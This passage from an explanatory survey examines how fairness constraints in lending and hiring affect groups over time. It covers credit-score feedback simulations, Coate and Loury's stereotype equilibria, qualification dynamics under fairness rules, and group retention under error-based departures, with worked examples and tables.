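The simulations Srinivasan reports, from a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues, repeat the lending round many times. *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (2022) describes the rules. Applicants arrive in a stream, each equally likely to come from either of two groups. The bank sees the applicant's group and credit score, a whole number from 1 up to some maximum, and accepts or rejects the application. As in the one-round model, repayments raise scores and defaults lower them, which changes the score distribution from which later applicants come.

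D'Amour and colleagues compared a bank that only maximises profit with one that also has to satisfy equal opportunity at every step. To simplify the second bank's task, they gave it the true score distributions and the exact repayment probability at each score, so its mistakes did not come from bad predictions.

As the first section described, the equal-opportunity bank gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans, and the gap in credit scores widened. The group's average credit, measured as its members' probability of repaying, fell by more than the other group's. If the number of applicants stays the same, the group's demand is proportional to this average. So in this simulation, equal opportunity itself led to relatively fewer qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group, which didn't happen in the one-round simulation with real scores.

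Whether a loan lowers the borrower's expected score depends on the size of the score changes. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which uses a similar lending problem, scores run from 1 to 10 and move up or down by one point. With equal steps, a loan lowers the expected score only if the repayment probability is below one half, compared with two thirds in the simulation of Liu and colleagues. The bank therefore has to lend to riskier applicants than in that simulation before its loans do harm.

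D'Amour and colleagues also found that approval rates can be equal at every step but unequal over the whole simulation. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Suppose the bank approves 80% of qualified applicants from both groups in the first year and 50% in the second. One group has 100 qualified applicants each year, and the other has 100 and then 40. Over both years, the approval rate for qualified applicants is 130/200 = 0.65 in the first group and 100/140 = 0.71 in the second.

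The group that lost most of its qualified applicants seems better served because fewer of them were left when the bank became stricter. If the strict year had come first, that group's rate would have been 82/140 = 0.59, and it would have seemed worse served than the other group. So when demand changes over time, even a long-term benefit rate partly depends on when a group's qualified applicants applied.

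*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) checked how much the choice of lender matters compared with the other assumptions. It simulated 768 versions of the lending problem using the same kind of credit-score data. The score gain after repayment ranged from 8 to 20 points, the loss after default from 16 to 40, and the cost of a default from 3 to 10 times the profit on a repaid loan. It measured long-term unfairness as the largest increase in the gap between white and Black applicants' approval rates.

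The choice between a profit-maximising lender and an equal-opportunity lender explained about 77% of the variation in that measure, and unfairness grew less under the profit-maximising lender. The bank's profit assumption explained about 9%, and the score penalty for default only 1.4%. This suggests that the result of D'Amour and colleagues doesn't depend on a particular penalty. But She and colleagues measured a gap in approval rates, not the number of qualified applicants, and either can worsen for a group without the other worsening.

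### When a fairer policy also costs the lender less

Loans can raise borrowers' creditworthiness as well as lower it, and when they raise it, the bank has better customers next time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when this improvement makes a fairer policy better for the lender too.

In the model of Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender chooses how much weight to give fairness, from 0 to 1, and sets a score cutoff for each group. On the existing data, a larger weight makes the policy fairer but increases the lender's loss. After the lender uses the policy once, scores change as in the model of Liu and colleagues, and the lender applies the same policy to the changed population. Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies by the lender's loss and the unfairness in this second round. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good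 on both measures and better on at least one.

Valdrighi and colleagues consider two kinds of fairness. Egalitarian fairness depends on the difference between the groups' losses, such as their refusal rates. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the loss of the worst-off group, so levelling down, such as refusing more people from the better-off group, doesn't improve it. They prove that giving more weight to Rawlsian fairness never raises either group's cutoff. Giving more weight to egalitarian fairness never raises the disadvantaged group's cutoff, but it can raise the other group's.

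#### The lender's one-sided gain

Suppose the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. A loan to an applicant with exactly that probability has zero expected profit. If the applicant repays and their probability rises to 0.90, the next loan has an expected profit of 0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 5 = 0.40. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The first loan therefore adds 0.83 × 0.40, or about 0.33, to the next round's expected profit, while a refusal would add nothing.

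Valdrighi and colleagues show that this holds generally when refusals cost the lender nothing. At the break-even point, lending a little more reduces the lender's later losses whenever repayment makes borrowers more creditworthy, however much a default hurts them. Under Rawlsian fairness, some fairer policy therefore dominates a policy that gives fairness no weight or very little. Under egalitarian fairness, the same result requires two more conditions. The lender must gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the other group, whose good customers it may now refuse. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other group, because the gap could then reopen in the opposite direction.

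The lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers gain, since it ignores what happens to those who default. If repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, then by the two-thirds rule of Liu and colleagues, lowering the cutoff from 0.83 towards 0.67 admits borrowers whose scores are expected to rise, but those admitted below 0.67 can expect their scores to fall. A moderate concern for fairness can therefore leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better off, while a stronger one may reduce the group's demand.

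#### Results on the credit-score data

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants, 88% white and 12% Black, based on the same 2003 credit scores. They measured a group's loss by its refusal rate. In the first experiment, a default cost the lender five times the profit on a repaid loan. Applicants' scores rose by 75 points after repayment, fell by 150 after a default, and fell by 50 after a refusal.

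Under Rawlsian fairness, the cutoff for white applicants stayed near 600 while the cutoff for Black applicants fell, and the lender's second-round loss went down for fairness weights between 0 and about 0.2. Under egalitarian fairness, the cutoff for white applicants rose to 700 by a weight of about 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender gave up more profit on them than it gained on Black applicants, and its loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

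The second experiment used Rawlsian fairness and varied the reward for repaying. For each reward, every policy below a minimum fairness weight was dominated.

| Score gain after repayment | Minimum fairness weight | Cutoff for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cutoff for Black applicants was about 655. The cutoff for white applicants did not change at any of these minimum weights. The more a borrower can gain from repaying, the stronger the case for lending to more people.

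These comparisons count only the lender's losses in the second round. Leaving out the first round makes no difference for someone at the break-even point, because the lender loses nothing on average on that person's first loan. But if the cutoff were 75 or 100 points lower, many of the new borrowers would default in the first round, and the lender would bear those losses before it saw any gain. So the table probably overstates how much fairness a profit-seeking lender would choose. The researchers warn against concluding that fairness is justified only when it saves the lender money.

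#### Better accuracy through lower qualification

The results change if the lender uses an accuracy-based loss, which counts every wrong decision, including refusing someone who would have repaid. This loss can fall when people become less creditworthy, because the lender is then right to refuse them.

Suppose a lender refuses someone whose probability of repaying is 0.5, and the refusal doesn't change their score. When the lender refuses them again in the next round, it is wrong with probability 0.5. Now suppose it had approved the first loan, and that repaying would not raise the score but defaulting would lower the probability of repayment to 0.2. Half the time the person repays, and the chance of an error in the next round is still 0.5. The other half of the time they default, the lender refuses them in the next round, and the chance that this is an error is only 0.2. The average chance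 of an error falls from 0.5 to 0.35, entirely because of the defaults.

In their third experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues tested this extreme case on the credit-score data. A default lowered a score by 150 points, and nothing could raise it. As the weight on fairness grew, the lender approved more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay, and the group's average probability of repaying fell. The lender's accuracy improved, so larger fairness weights did better than small ones on both accuracy and fairness. When refusals counted as zero loss, the same policies brought the lender no gain. This measure is more natural for lending, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. But anyone who judges a lending system by its overall accuracy could mistake a decline in the group's creditworthiness for better decisions.

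One loss that Valdrighi and colleagues consider for a group is the share of its members who would repay but don't get a loan. Like the number of unsatisfied claims in the previous section, this share falls when people who are refused loans become unable to repay. This makes it a misleading measure of fairness if refusal can lower a score more than default does. Suppose someone's repayment probability is 0.5, it drops to 0.4 after a default or 0.1 after a refusal, and the lender will refuse them next time after either one. If the lender refuses them now, the chance that they are wrongly refused next time is 0.1. If it lends to them now, the chance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, because they may default and still be able to repay later. By this measure, refusing the loan is fairer, even though it leaves the person much less creditworthy.

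### If refusal also does harm

The worry about overlending rests largely on the assumption that being refused a loan leaves an applicant no worse off. Liu and colleagues concede that a refused application can lower a credit score, but they consider the effect small compared with that of a default. According to She and colleagues, the effect could build up, because someone refused by one bank may apply to several others, and each lender's credit check can lower the score further.

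It is easy to work out how large the effect would have to be. If a refusal costs $h$ points, a loan is better for the applicant's expected score whenever $225\rho-150>-h$, that is, when

$$\rho>\frac{150-h}{225}.$$

With no penalty for refusal, the cutoff is a repayment probability of 0.67. A 5-point penalty lowers it only to 0.64, while the 50-point penalty that Valdrighi and colleagues used in two of their three experiments lowers it to 0.44. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.6 loses 15 points on average from a loan, so the loan is the better option if the penalty for refusal is more than 15 points.

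A penalty of 50 points would reverse the result of the earlier example with 300 applicants. The number of qualified applicants would fall from 190 to 160 if the bank refused everyone, to 176 if it lent to the first 100, to 183 if it lent to the first 200, and to 185.5 if it lent to all of them. Demand would fall under every policy, but least under the most generous one. Comparing demand before and after a fairness requirement would be misleading here, because demand would have fallen further without the requirement.

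Liu and colleagues show in a footnote how to include refusals in their model. They replace the effect of a loan with the difference between the effects of a loan and a refusal, then shift the whole outcome curve down by the harm that refusing everyone would do. Their results hold if that difference is larger for people with higher scores and the group's mean score still doesn't fall when the bank maximizes profit without a fairness constraint. A small penalty for refusal might well satisfy the second condition. A penalty of 50 points does not satisfy it in the example above, because the profit-maximizing bank lends to the first 100 and leaves the group with 176 qualified applicants instead of 190.

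A credit score may also not reflect much of the harm from being refused a loan. Someone who can't borrow for training or a car may earn less for years without any change in their score, and be less able to repay a loan later. Refusals could also discourage people from becoming creditworthy. The model leaves out this effect because scores in it change only through the bank's decisions and people's repayments.

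## Incentives to qualify and qualification over many rounds

People can also change their qualifications, for example by studying for a job or paying their bills on time to become creditworthy. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how employers and lenders will treat them. A fairness rule changes that treatment, so it can change how many people qualify before anyone has received a job or a loan.

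Such a rule can affect the gap between the groups' qualification rates, the rates themselves and the number of qualified people, and these do not always improve together. The gap can close because both rates fell. If one group is much larger than the other, the total number of qualified people can fall while the smaller group's rate rises.

### Employers' beliefs and workers' effort

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) asked whether affirmative action would improve employers' opinions of minority workers enough for the policy to end eventually. In their model, employers assign workers from two groups, B and W, to an ordinary job or a better one. Every worker wants the better job, but an employer gains from giving it to a worker only if that worker is qualified.

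Workers decide whether to qualify before they meet an employer. The cost of qualifying varies from person to person, but in the same way in both groups, so neither group is more able. The employer sees a worker's group and test result, which tends to be higher for qualified workers, and sets a minimum result for each group. The fewer qualified people it expects in a group, the higher it sets that minimum.

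If the better job is worth $\omega$ to a worker and the standard is $s$, then

$$\text{benefit of qualifying}=\omega\,\bigl[F_u(s)-F_q(s)\bigr],$$

where $F_u(s)$ and $F_q(s)$ are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker fall short of the standard. The benefit is zero if the standard is so low that everyone meets it or so high that nobody does, and it peaks somewhere in between. Lowering a very high standard therefore encourages people to qualify, while lowering a standard that is already below the peak discourages them.

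In equilibrium, employers expect a certain share of a group to be qualified and set the standard accordingly, and exactly that share finds it worthwhile to qualify. More than one belief can confirm itself in this way. If employers hold a pessimistic belief about group B and an optimistic one about group W, B workers face a higher standard and fewer of them qualify, which confirms what employers thought. Coate and Loury call the pessimistic belief a negative stereotype, although it is accurate. No employer can end it alone, because workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet.

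### One worker's decision

Coate and Loury work through a simple case in which the test has three possible results. Suppose qualified workers pass with probability 0.7, unqualified workers fail with probability 0.8, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 2 from a qualified worker in the better job and loses 3 from an unqualified one, so it gives a worker that job only if the chance that the worker is qualified is at least 60%.

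Employers accept W workers whose test results are unclear, but accept B workers only if they pass. A W worker who qualifies is certain to get the better job, worth 0.7, while one who doesn't still has a 0.2 chance of it, worth 0.14. Qualifying is therefore worth 0.56 to W workers, and the 56% of them whose costs are below that qualify. A B worker who qualifies has a 0.7 chance of the better job, worth 0.49, and one who doesn't has no chance, so 49% of B workers qualify. Given these shares, the probability that a worker with an unclear result is qualified is 66% for a W worker and 59% for a B worker, so it is in employers' interest to accept the W worker and refuse the B worker.

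Now a regulator requires employers to put the same share of each group in the better job, which is demographic parity. The regulator can't require equal standards because it doesn't see the test results. Suppose 95% of workers are in group W. Employers could comply by not promoting W workers with unclear results, but they would have to turn down 19 of them to narrow the gap as much as promoting one more B worker would. It costs them less to keep the W standard and promote B workers with unclear results, along with some who fail the test.

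In the resulting equilibrium, a B worker who fails the test still has a 21% chance of getting the better job. Qualifying still guarantees the job, which is worth 0.7. But a B worker who doesn't qualify now has a 37% chance of getting it, a chance worth 0.26, so the benefit of qualifying is only 0.44. A B worker whose cost of qualifying is 0.46 would have qualified before the rule and now doesn't.

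| | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate in group W | 56% | 56% |
| Qualification rate in group B | 49% | 44% |
| Gap in qualification | 7 points | 12 points |
| Qualified people per 1,000 B workers | 490 | 440 |
| People in the better job per 1,000 B workers | 343 | 648 |
| Qualified people in the better job per 1,000 B workers | 343 | 440 |

This would also count as a complete success under equal opportunity. The share of qualified B workers who get the better job rises from 343/490 = 0.70 to 440/440 = 1.00, the same as in group W, even though the number of qualified B workers falls by about a tenth.

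Although demand falls, every worker in group B is better off under the rule, including the one with a cost of 0.46, whose expected gain rises from 0.03 to 0.26. Employers are worse off, because they have 208 unqualified people in the better job for every 1,000 B workers. B workers keep their gains only while the rule lasts, since employers would go back to requiring a pass if the regulator lifted the rule.

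Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The rule also allows an equilibrium in which 56% of both groups qualify and employers treat them alike, but it is unstable. If employers believe that slightly fewer B workers are qualified, the rule requires them to promote some who fail. This reduces B workers' incentive to qualify and confirms the employers' doubts. Starting from 49%, the share of qualified B workers drops to about 48% in the next round and keeps falling towards 44%.

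### When the rule removes the stereotype

Lowering a standard lets more workers clear it, but below the level at which the incentive to qualify peaks, it also leads fewer workers to qualify and do well on the test. Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action removes the stereotype if a lower standard always increases promotions despite this second effect. Equal promotion rates then require equal standards, so both groups have the same incentive to qualify and do so at the same rate. The regulator can then lift the rule without employers changing their behaviour.

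As a rough guide, this happens if test results are only weakly related to qualification, or if qualifying would not be worth the cost to the average worker even under the most encouraging standard. The example meets neither condition, because a failed test proves that a worker is unqualified and the largest possible benefit, 0.56, exceeds the average cost of 0.50.

Removing the stereotype closes the gap in qualification, but it doesn't guarantee that more people qualify. Coate and Loury note that employers might come to think less of W workers instead of more of B workers, which could leave both groups worse off.

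They also consider B workers who face higher costs of qualifying, perhaps because they went to worse schools. Employers then have good reason to expect fewer of them to qualify. A modest step towards equal promotion rates gets more B workers into the better job. It narrows the gap in qualification if both standards start above the peak, but widens it if both start below.

Coate and Loury generally prefer to pay a bonus to B workers who get the better job, because this makes qualifying more worthwhile at any standard. Paying employers to promote B workers leads them to lower the standard, and a large payment can backfire as the rule does. But if employers promote no B workers and so none qualify, neither payment can change this, and affirmative action seems to be the only remedy.

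Laboratory experiments have produced more favourable results for affirmative action than the theory predicts. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the equilibrium without a stereotype, but not the patronizing one, because participants invested more than predicted. They attributed this to a certainty effect, a tendency to give extra weight to sure outcomes. That would matter in the example above, where qualifying makes the better job certain. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created discrimination in a simple labour market and then subsidised firms for hiring the workers they had discriminated against. Subsidies of different sizes and durations practically eliminated the discrimination. However, making an investment choice in a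 laboratory is very different from deciding how hard to work through years of school.

### Acceptance as a help or a reason to try less

In Coate and Loury's model, workers respond to the standard they expect to face. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) instead models how people respond to the decision they have just received, and follows the results over many rounds.

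In their model, a person is either qualified or unqualified, and the lender sees only a feature, such as a credit score, that is related to this. The chance that someone is qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the lender accepts them. Write $T_{10}$ for the chance that a qualified person stays qualified after a refusal and $T_{11}$ for the chance after an acceptance. Likewise, $T_{00}$ and $T_{01}$ are an unqualified person's chances of becoming qualified after a refusal and an acceptance. If the lender accepts a share $a_1$ of qualified people and $a_0$ of unqualified people, a group's qualification rate $q_t$ changes according to

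$$q_{t+1}=q_t\bigl[a_1T_{11}+(1-a_1)T_{10}\bigr]+(1-q_t)\bigl[a_0T_{01}+(1-a_0)T_{00}\bigr].$$

Acceptance can raise these chances by giving people resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It can also lower them, because people who already have what they wanted may stop trying (the "lack of motivation" effect). The theorems cover cases where the same effect dominates for both qualified and unqualified people.

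Suppose 400 people in a group of 1,000 are qualified. A strict lender accepts 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the others, while a lenient one accepts 90% and 40%. If acceptance raises the chance of staying qualified from 0.5 to 0.7 and the chance of becoming qualified from 0.1 to 0.5, the number of qualified people under the strict lender falls to 372 in the next round and eventually settles at about 346. Under the lenient lender, it rises to 428 and settles at about 448. If acceptance instead lowers these chances, from 0.7 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.1, the number settles at about 477 under the strict lender and 415 under the lenient one.

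The theorems don't cover the lending model of Liu and colleagues, in which a loan helps people who repay and hurts those who default. Zhang and colleagues say that fairness rules can't in general be compared in such mixed cases, because slight changes in the probabilities may reverse the result.

### What fairness rules do in the long run

Zhang and colleagues compare a lender that maximises its profit in each round with one that does the same under a demographic parity or equal opportunity constraint. They consider cases in which the qualification rates have only one equilibrium.

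Suppose the two groups have the same spread of scores among qualified people and the same spread among unqualified people, but one group finds it harder to become or stay qualified. Both fairness rules then make the lender lower its cutoff for the disadvantaged group and raise it for the other. The table compares the long-run results with those of a lender that has no fairness rule.

| | If acceptance helps | If acceptance reduces effort |
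|---|---|---|
| Gap in qualification | Narrows | Widens |
| Disadvantaged group's qualification rate | Rises | Falls |
| Other group's qualification rate | Falls | Rises |

When acceptance helps, the gap therefore narrows because the disadvantaged group's qualification rate rises and the other group's falls. If nobody joins or leaves the groups, the number of qualified people in the disadvantaged group rises with its rate, but the total across both groups may not. In a population divided 12% to 88%, a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in the larger group's rate cancels out a rise of 5 points in the smaller group's.

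The researchers also calculated the gap for randomly chosen transition chances. They list nine cases in which acceptance reduced effort, and in all of them equal opportunity widened the gap and demographic parity widened it more. For example, one gap was 18 percentage points without a rule, 21 under equal opportunity and 28 under demographic parity. In the nine cases in which acceptance helped, both rules narrowed the gap, and demographic parity narrowed it more. The largest change was from 61 points without a rule to 49 under equal opportunity and 36 under demographic parity. But in five of these nine cases, even demographic parity removed less than a tenth of the gap.

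The results differ if the groups respond to decisions in the same way but their scores differ. Zhang and colleagues consider the case where qualified people have similar scores in both groups, but unqualified people tend to have lower scores in the disadvantaged group. If acceptance helps and a good borrower is profitable enough relative to a bad one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity can narrow it or put the other group behind. In their calculations, demographic parity nearly eliminated the gap in all nine cases. It reversed the order in five of them, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In one case, the gap was 26 points without a rule, 17 under equal opportunity and 0.2 under demographic parity.

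The researchers also show that either fairness rule can create a gap in qualification rates between two groups whose scores differ but who would have reached the same rate without a rule.

Zhang and colleagues then used credit-score data in which 34% of Black people and 76% of white people initially repaid. They chose the transition chances themselves, mostly so that acceptance would help. Demographic parity generally led to similar repayment rates when both groups responded to decisions in the same way. Equal opportunity was less reliable. When qualified people rarely stayed qualified after the lender refused them, inequality under equal opportunity grew as loans became more helpful to unqualified borrowers. In a separate simulation based on reoffending data, the rates did not always settle, and under some transition chances they alternated between two values.

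A fairness rule fixes the relation between the two groups' cutoffs, but many pairs of cutoffs satisfy it. If acceptance helps people qualify later, lowering both cutoffs below the most profitable fair pair raises both groups' long-run qualification rates. If acceptance reduces effort, the lender can get the same result by raising both cutoffs above that pair. Either change reduces profit in the current round, although the lender may earn more later. Directly improving people's chances of becoming or staying qualified, for instance by supporting those the lender refuses, raises qualification rates in either case.

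### A model in which refusal does most of the harm

Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, reach a more favourable conclusion about fairness rules. They describe a group by the average probability $\mu$ that its members would repay a loan, which is also its expected qualification rate. If the bank lends to a share $p$ of the group, and those borrowers have an average repayment probability of $m$, the next average is

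$$\mu_{t+1}=\beta\,p\,m+\nu\,(1-p).$$

In one of Williams and Kolter's examples, $\beta$ is 0.99 and $\nu$ is 0.2. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.5 then contributes 0.495 to the next average after a loan but 0.2 after a refusal. Lending raises the average whenever the repayment probability is above about 0.2. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a loan improves a borrower's expected score only if the repayment probability is above two thirds, so Williams and Kolter's bank can lend to much riskier applicants before it does harm.

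Without a fairness rule, even a bank that plans ahead may be unwilling to accept early losses on the weaker group. It accepts such losses if better borrowers will make up for them soon enough. In the example, the bank earns 25% on repaid loans and values the next round's profit at 60% of the current round's. A group whose average repayment probability starts at 0.76 or higher ends up with an average of 0.976, while a group that starts lower ends up at 0.617.

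Williams and Kolter prove that demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and a rule that ignores group membership all lead the groups to the same long-run average, as long as the bank's profit on a repaid loan is not too large. In their example, the profit can be up to nearly four times the amount lent. Under each rule, the weaker group faces a cutoff no higher than the other group's. Within the range of cutoffs the bank would use, a lower cutoff leads to a higher long-run average, so the weaker group catches up.

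The average at which the groups meet depends on the rule. In a simulation with Black and white applicants' credit scores, the white group improved greatly and the Black group stagnated when there was no rule. Equal opportunity improved both groups. Demographic parity lowered the white group's average at first but eventually left both groups better off than when they started. Ignoring race also closed the gap, but it harmed both groups and left them worse off than any other policy did. If the groups' sizes stay fixed, the expected number of qualified people therefore fell when race was ignored and rose under equal opportunity and demographic parity.

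These results depend on both groups responding to loans and refusals in the same way, which Zhang and colleagues do not assume, and on how well the bank judges each group. Williams and Kolter find that if the bank ranks applicants less accurately in one group than in the other, no fairness rule brings the groups' averages together, except in special cases. If the bank is equally inaccurate for both groups, the averages still converge, but the highest average the groups can reach is lower.

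### What fairness costs the lender

Jabbari and Wang study when the long-run gain from more creditworthy customers makes up for the cost of a fairness rule. Their rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the bank's decisions, and they define its price as

$$\text{price of fairness}=1-\frac{\text{profit of the best fair policy}}{\text{profit of the best policy}},$$

taking the worst case over possible populations. A price of 0.2 means that the bank gives up a fifth of its profit.

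In a single round, the share of profit lost to the fairness rule can approach 100% as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the two groups are almost identical. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same average score, and only ten people, all in group A, are likely enough to repay that a loan would be profitable or raise their expected scores. Lending to them would raise group A's average and open a gap. If the bank must keep the averages exactly equal and won't make loans that lose money and lower scores, it has to refuse those ten as well. The bank then gives up all its profit, and the rule prevents a gain in creditworthiness that would have harmed nobody.

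Over many rounds, the bank can invest in borrowers. Jabbari and Wang distinguish people whose loans are profitable and raise their expected scores, people whose loans are unprofitable but raise their expected scores, and people whose loans are unprofitable and do not raise their expected scores. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues used and a default costing four times the profit on a repaid loan, people in the second category have repayment probabilities between 0.67 and 0.80. A bank interested only in current profit refuses them, but under an investment policy it lends to them in both groups until their scores rise enough to make them profitable.

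Jabbari and Wang analyse two such policies. One lends in each round to people in the first two categories who have not yet failed. If scores run up to 100 and people in these categories account for just over 10 points of the gap between the groups, the policy has at least a 99% chance of eventually removing more than 5 points of the gap. As the number of rounds grows, the price of fairness falls to roughly the borrowers' initial chance of failure, which Jabbari and Wang assume is small. This last result applies only if the rule permits a final gap of at least 10 points, plus an allowance for people the bank never lends to.

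The assumptions are demanding. Each success must cut a borrower's chance of failure to a third or less of its previous level, and even the riskiest borrowers must start with a very low chance of failure. If the highest starting chance were 1%, the bank would expect to lose money on a borrower only if a default cost it more than 99 times the profit on a repaid loan, so in ordinary lending the bank would have hardly anyone to invest in.

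The other policy lends to everyone in the first two categories. The bank makes several loans to each person before updating their score, so a single unlucky default matters less. The theorem gives a long-run price of zero, again if the fairness rule is loose enough. The theorem assumes that a loan would raise anyone's expected score by at least one point. Taken literally, this means lending isn't expected to harm anyone, so everyone can reach the top score and the gap can vanish.

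In both cases, the bank loses money in the early rounds. These losses are finite, so they become negligible when the bank averages its profit over an unlimited number of rounds. A bank that discounts future profit, like the one in Williams and Kolter's example, might never make the investment.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than a bank that maximised current profit and two banks that limited the gap in each round. The simulated success probabilities rose linearly with the score, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the first policy, but the price of fairness was still small.

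When these policies work, they close the gap by raising scores, and demand under equal opportunity then grows in both groups. But neither policy helps people whose loans would lose money and lower their scores. Their scores stay the same, so part of the gap remains if one group has more of these people.

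## Applicants who leave or never apply

A lender's decisions can also change how many people apply. Someone it refuses may not come back, and someone who expects a refusal may never apply. These people are missing from the lender's figures even though they are no less creditworthy than before. Their absence lowers the group's demand under demographic parity and, if they would have repaid, under equal opportunity too.

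### Retention and the size of a group

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, modelled how a group's size responds to the way a system treats its members. (Zhang also led the 2020 study of qualification described in the previous section.) If $N_t$ is the number of people from a group in round $t$, the number in the next round is

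$$N_{t+1}=\pi_t N_t+\beta,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the retention rate, the share of current users who stay, and $\beta$ is the number of new arrivals. With a constant retention rate, the group stops growing or shrinking when arrivals exactly replace the people who leave, which happens at

$$N=\frac{\beta}{1-\pi}.$$

With 100 arrivals per round, a retention rate of 0.9 sustains a group of 100/0.1 = 1,000 people, while a rate of 0.8 sustains only 100/0.2 = 500, because the share of members who leave each round doubles. If retention drops from 0.9 to 0.8 in a group of 1,000, the group falls to 900 members in the next round and 820 in the one after, then gradually approaches 500.

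Zhang and colleagues suggest that loan and job applicants stay if they are successful, while users of speech recognition or medical diagnosis stay if the system is accurate. Their example is a voice assistant that understands native speakers better than non-native speakers. If non-native speakers stop using it, the company collects less of their speech, and the next version may understand them even less well.

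### Why the disparity grows

Zhang and colleagues mostly analyse people who leave because of errors. In each round, the decision-maker sets a score cutoff for each group to make as few errors as possible overall, subject to a fairness rule. The rule ties the two cutoffs together, so the decision-maker usually can't choose the best cutoff for both groups. Because the decision-maker counts errors across the whole population, the cutoffs favour the larger group. That group then has less reason to leave, and its share grows further.

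A made-up example shows the loop at work. Suppose equal opportunity allows a range of cutoff pairs, which run from the pair that suits group B best ($x=0$) to the pair that suits group A best ($x=1$). The error rates are

$$e_A=0.10+0.20(1-x)^2,\qquad e_B=0.10+0.20x^2,$$

and each group's retention rate is one minus its error rate. The value of $x$ that minimises total errors turns out to equal group A's share of the population. In each round 40 people arrive from group A and 60 from group B, and the first round contains only these arrivals.

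| | Round 1 | Round 18 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A | 40 | 208 | 194 |
| People in group B | 60 | 441 | 524 |
| Group A's share | 40% | 32% | 27% |
| Retention rate in group A | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Retention rate in group B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The decision-maker satisfies equal opportunity exactly in every round, so the measured bias is always zero, but group A's share falls from 40% to 27%. If each group had its own best cutoff, both error rates would be 10% and the long-run numbers would be 400 and 600.

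Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever their monotonicity condition holds. Under this condition, when a group's share of the population rises, the resulting decisions raise its retention rate and lower the other group's. The theorem also assumes that the groups start in the same proportion as their arrivals and that both grow in the first round, as they do when a system starts out almost empty. The group with the lower retention rate in the first round then loses share in every later round. Its retention rate keeps falling, while the other group's keeps rising. If the two rates are equal at the start, the shares never change.

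The condition holds quite widely. It is enough that the decision-maker minimises an average over everyone, that people leave because of the same quantity it is minimising, and that a change in the groups' shares always changes how well each group does. Zhang and colleagues show that equal opportunity, demographic parity and a single cutoff for everyone all meet the condition when people leave because of errors and each group's scores keep the same distribution. (Their version of equal opportunity equalises approval rates among unqualified people, but they say that the analysis is essentially the same for qualified people.)

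These rules equalise approval rates, but people are leaving because of errors, so the drift continues. Two groups can have the same approval rate and very different error rates. If applicants leave because they are refused, demographic parity gives both groups the same retention rate and the drift doesn't start, so the right criterion depends on why people leave. An error-based model also fits lending slightly oddly, because it treats a borrower who defaults as a dissatisfied customer, just like an applicant the bank wrongly refuses.

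Even a group with more arrivals can lose share and end up as a minority if the system is less accurate at telling its qualified members from its unqualified ones.

#### Does the group actually shrink?

The theorem is about shares, not numbers of people. Zhang and colleagues state in a footnote that both groups always grow in this version of the model. Their proof establishes this for the group that is pulling ahead, but the other group can shrink. In the example, group A peaks at 208 people in round 18 and then declines to 194, as its falling retention rate outweighs its growth.

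The paper also warns that a group may disappear entirely. This can't happen when arrivals are constant, because group A always has at least the 40 people who have just arrived. Its share can approach zero only if almost nobody leaves the other group. In a variant where errors also discourage new arrivals, a group can shrink much further.

Departures can change a group's qualification rate as well as its size. In another variant, qualified people respond to wrongful refusals and unqualified people to wrongful approvals. If the growing group benefits from higher cutoffs, both cutoffs rise over time. The decision-maker then refuses more qualified people, more of them leave, and the qualification rate falls in both groups. Demand under equal opportunity therefore falls in the shrinking group both because its share is smaller and because fewer of its members are qualified. Zhang and colleagues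 prove that the disparity grows faster in this variant than when the qualification rate stays fixed, as long as the rate changes slowly.

### What the experiments found

In the main simulation, Zhang and colleagues drew scores for two groups and set each group's retention rate to one minus its error rate. They varied the number of arrivals and recorded the final make-up of the population. Under equal opportunity, demographic parity and a single cutoff, group B ended up with most of the places, even when group A had more arrivals. Under some rules, a small change in arrivals greatly changed the final population. A fourth rule, which required equal error rates, kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals.

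The simulation has no comparison run without a fairness rule, which limits what it shows about such rules. Given the score distributions the paper lists, even the ideal cutoff for each group would misjudge about 7% of group A but less than 2% of group B. With equal arrivals, group A would then make up less than a fifth of the population. Much of the imbalance therefore comes from the scores rather than the rule.

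In the same figures, the equal-error rule can't reduce group A's error rate below 7%, so it has to raise group B's to at least that level. The rule levels down, keeping the groups in balance partly by making more mistakes about group B and driving its members away.

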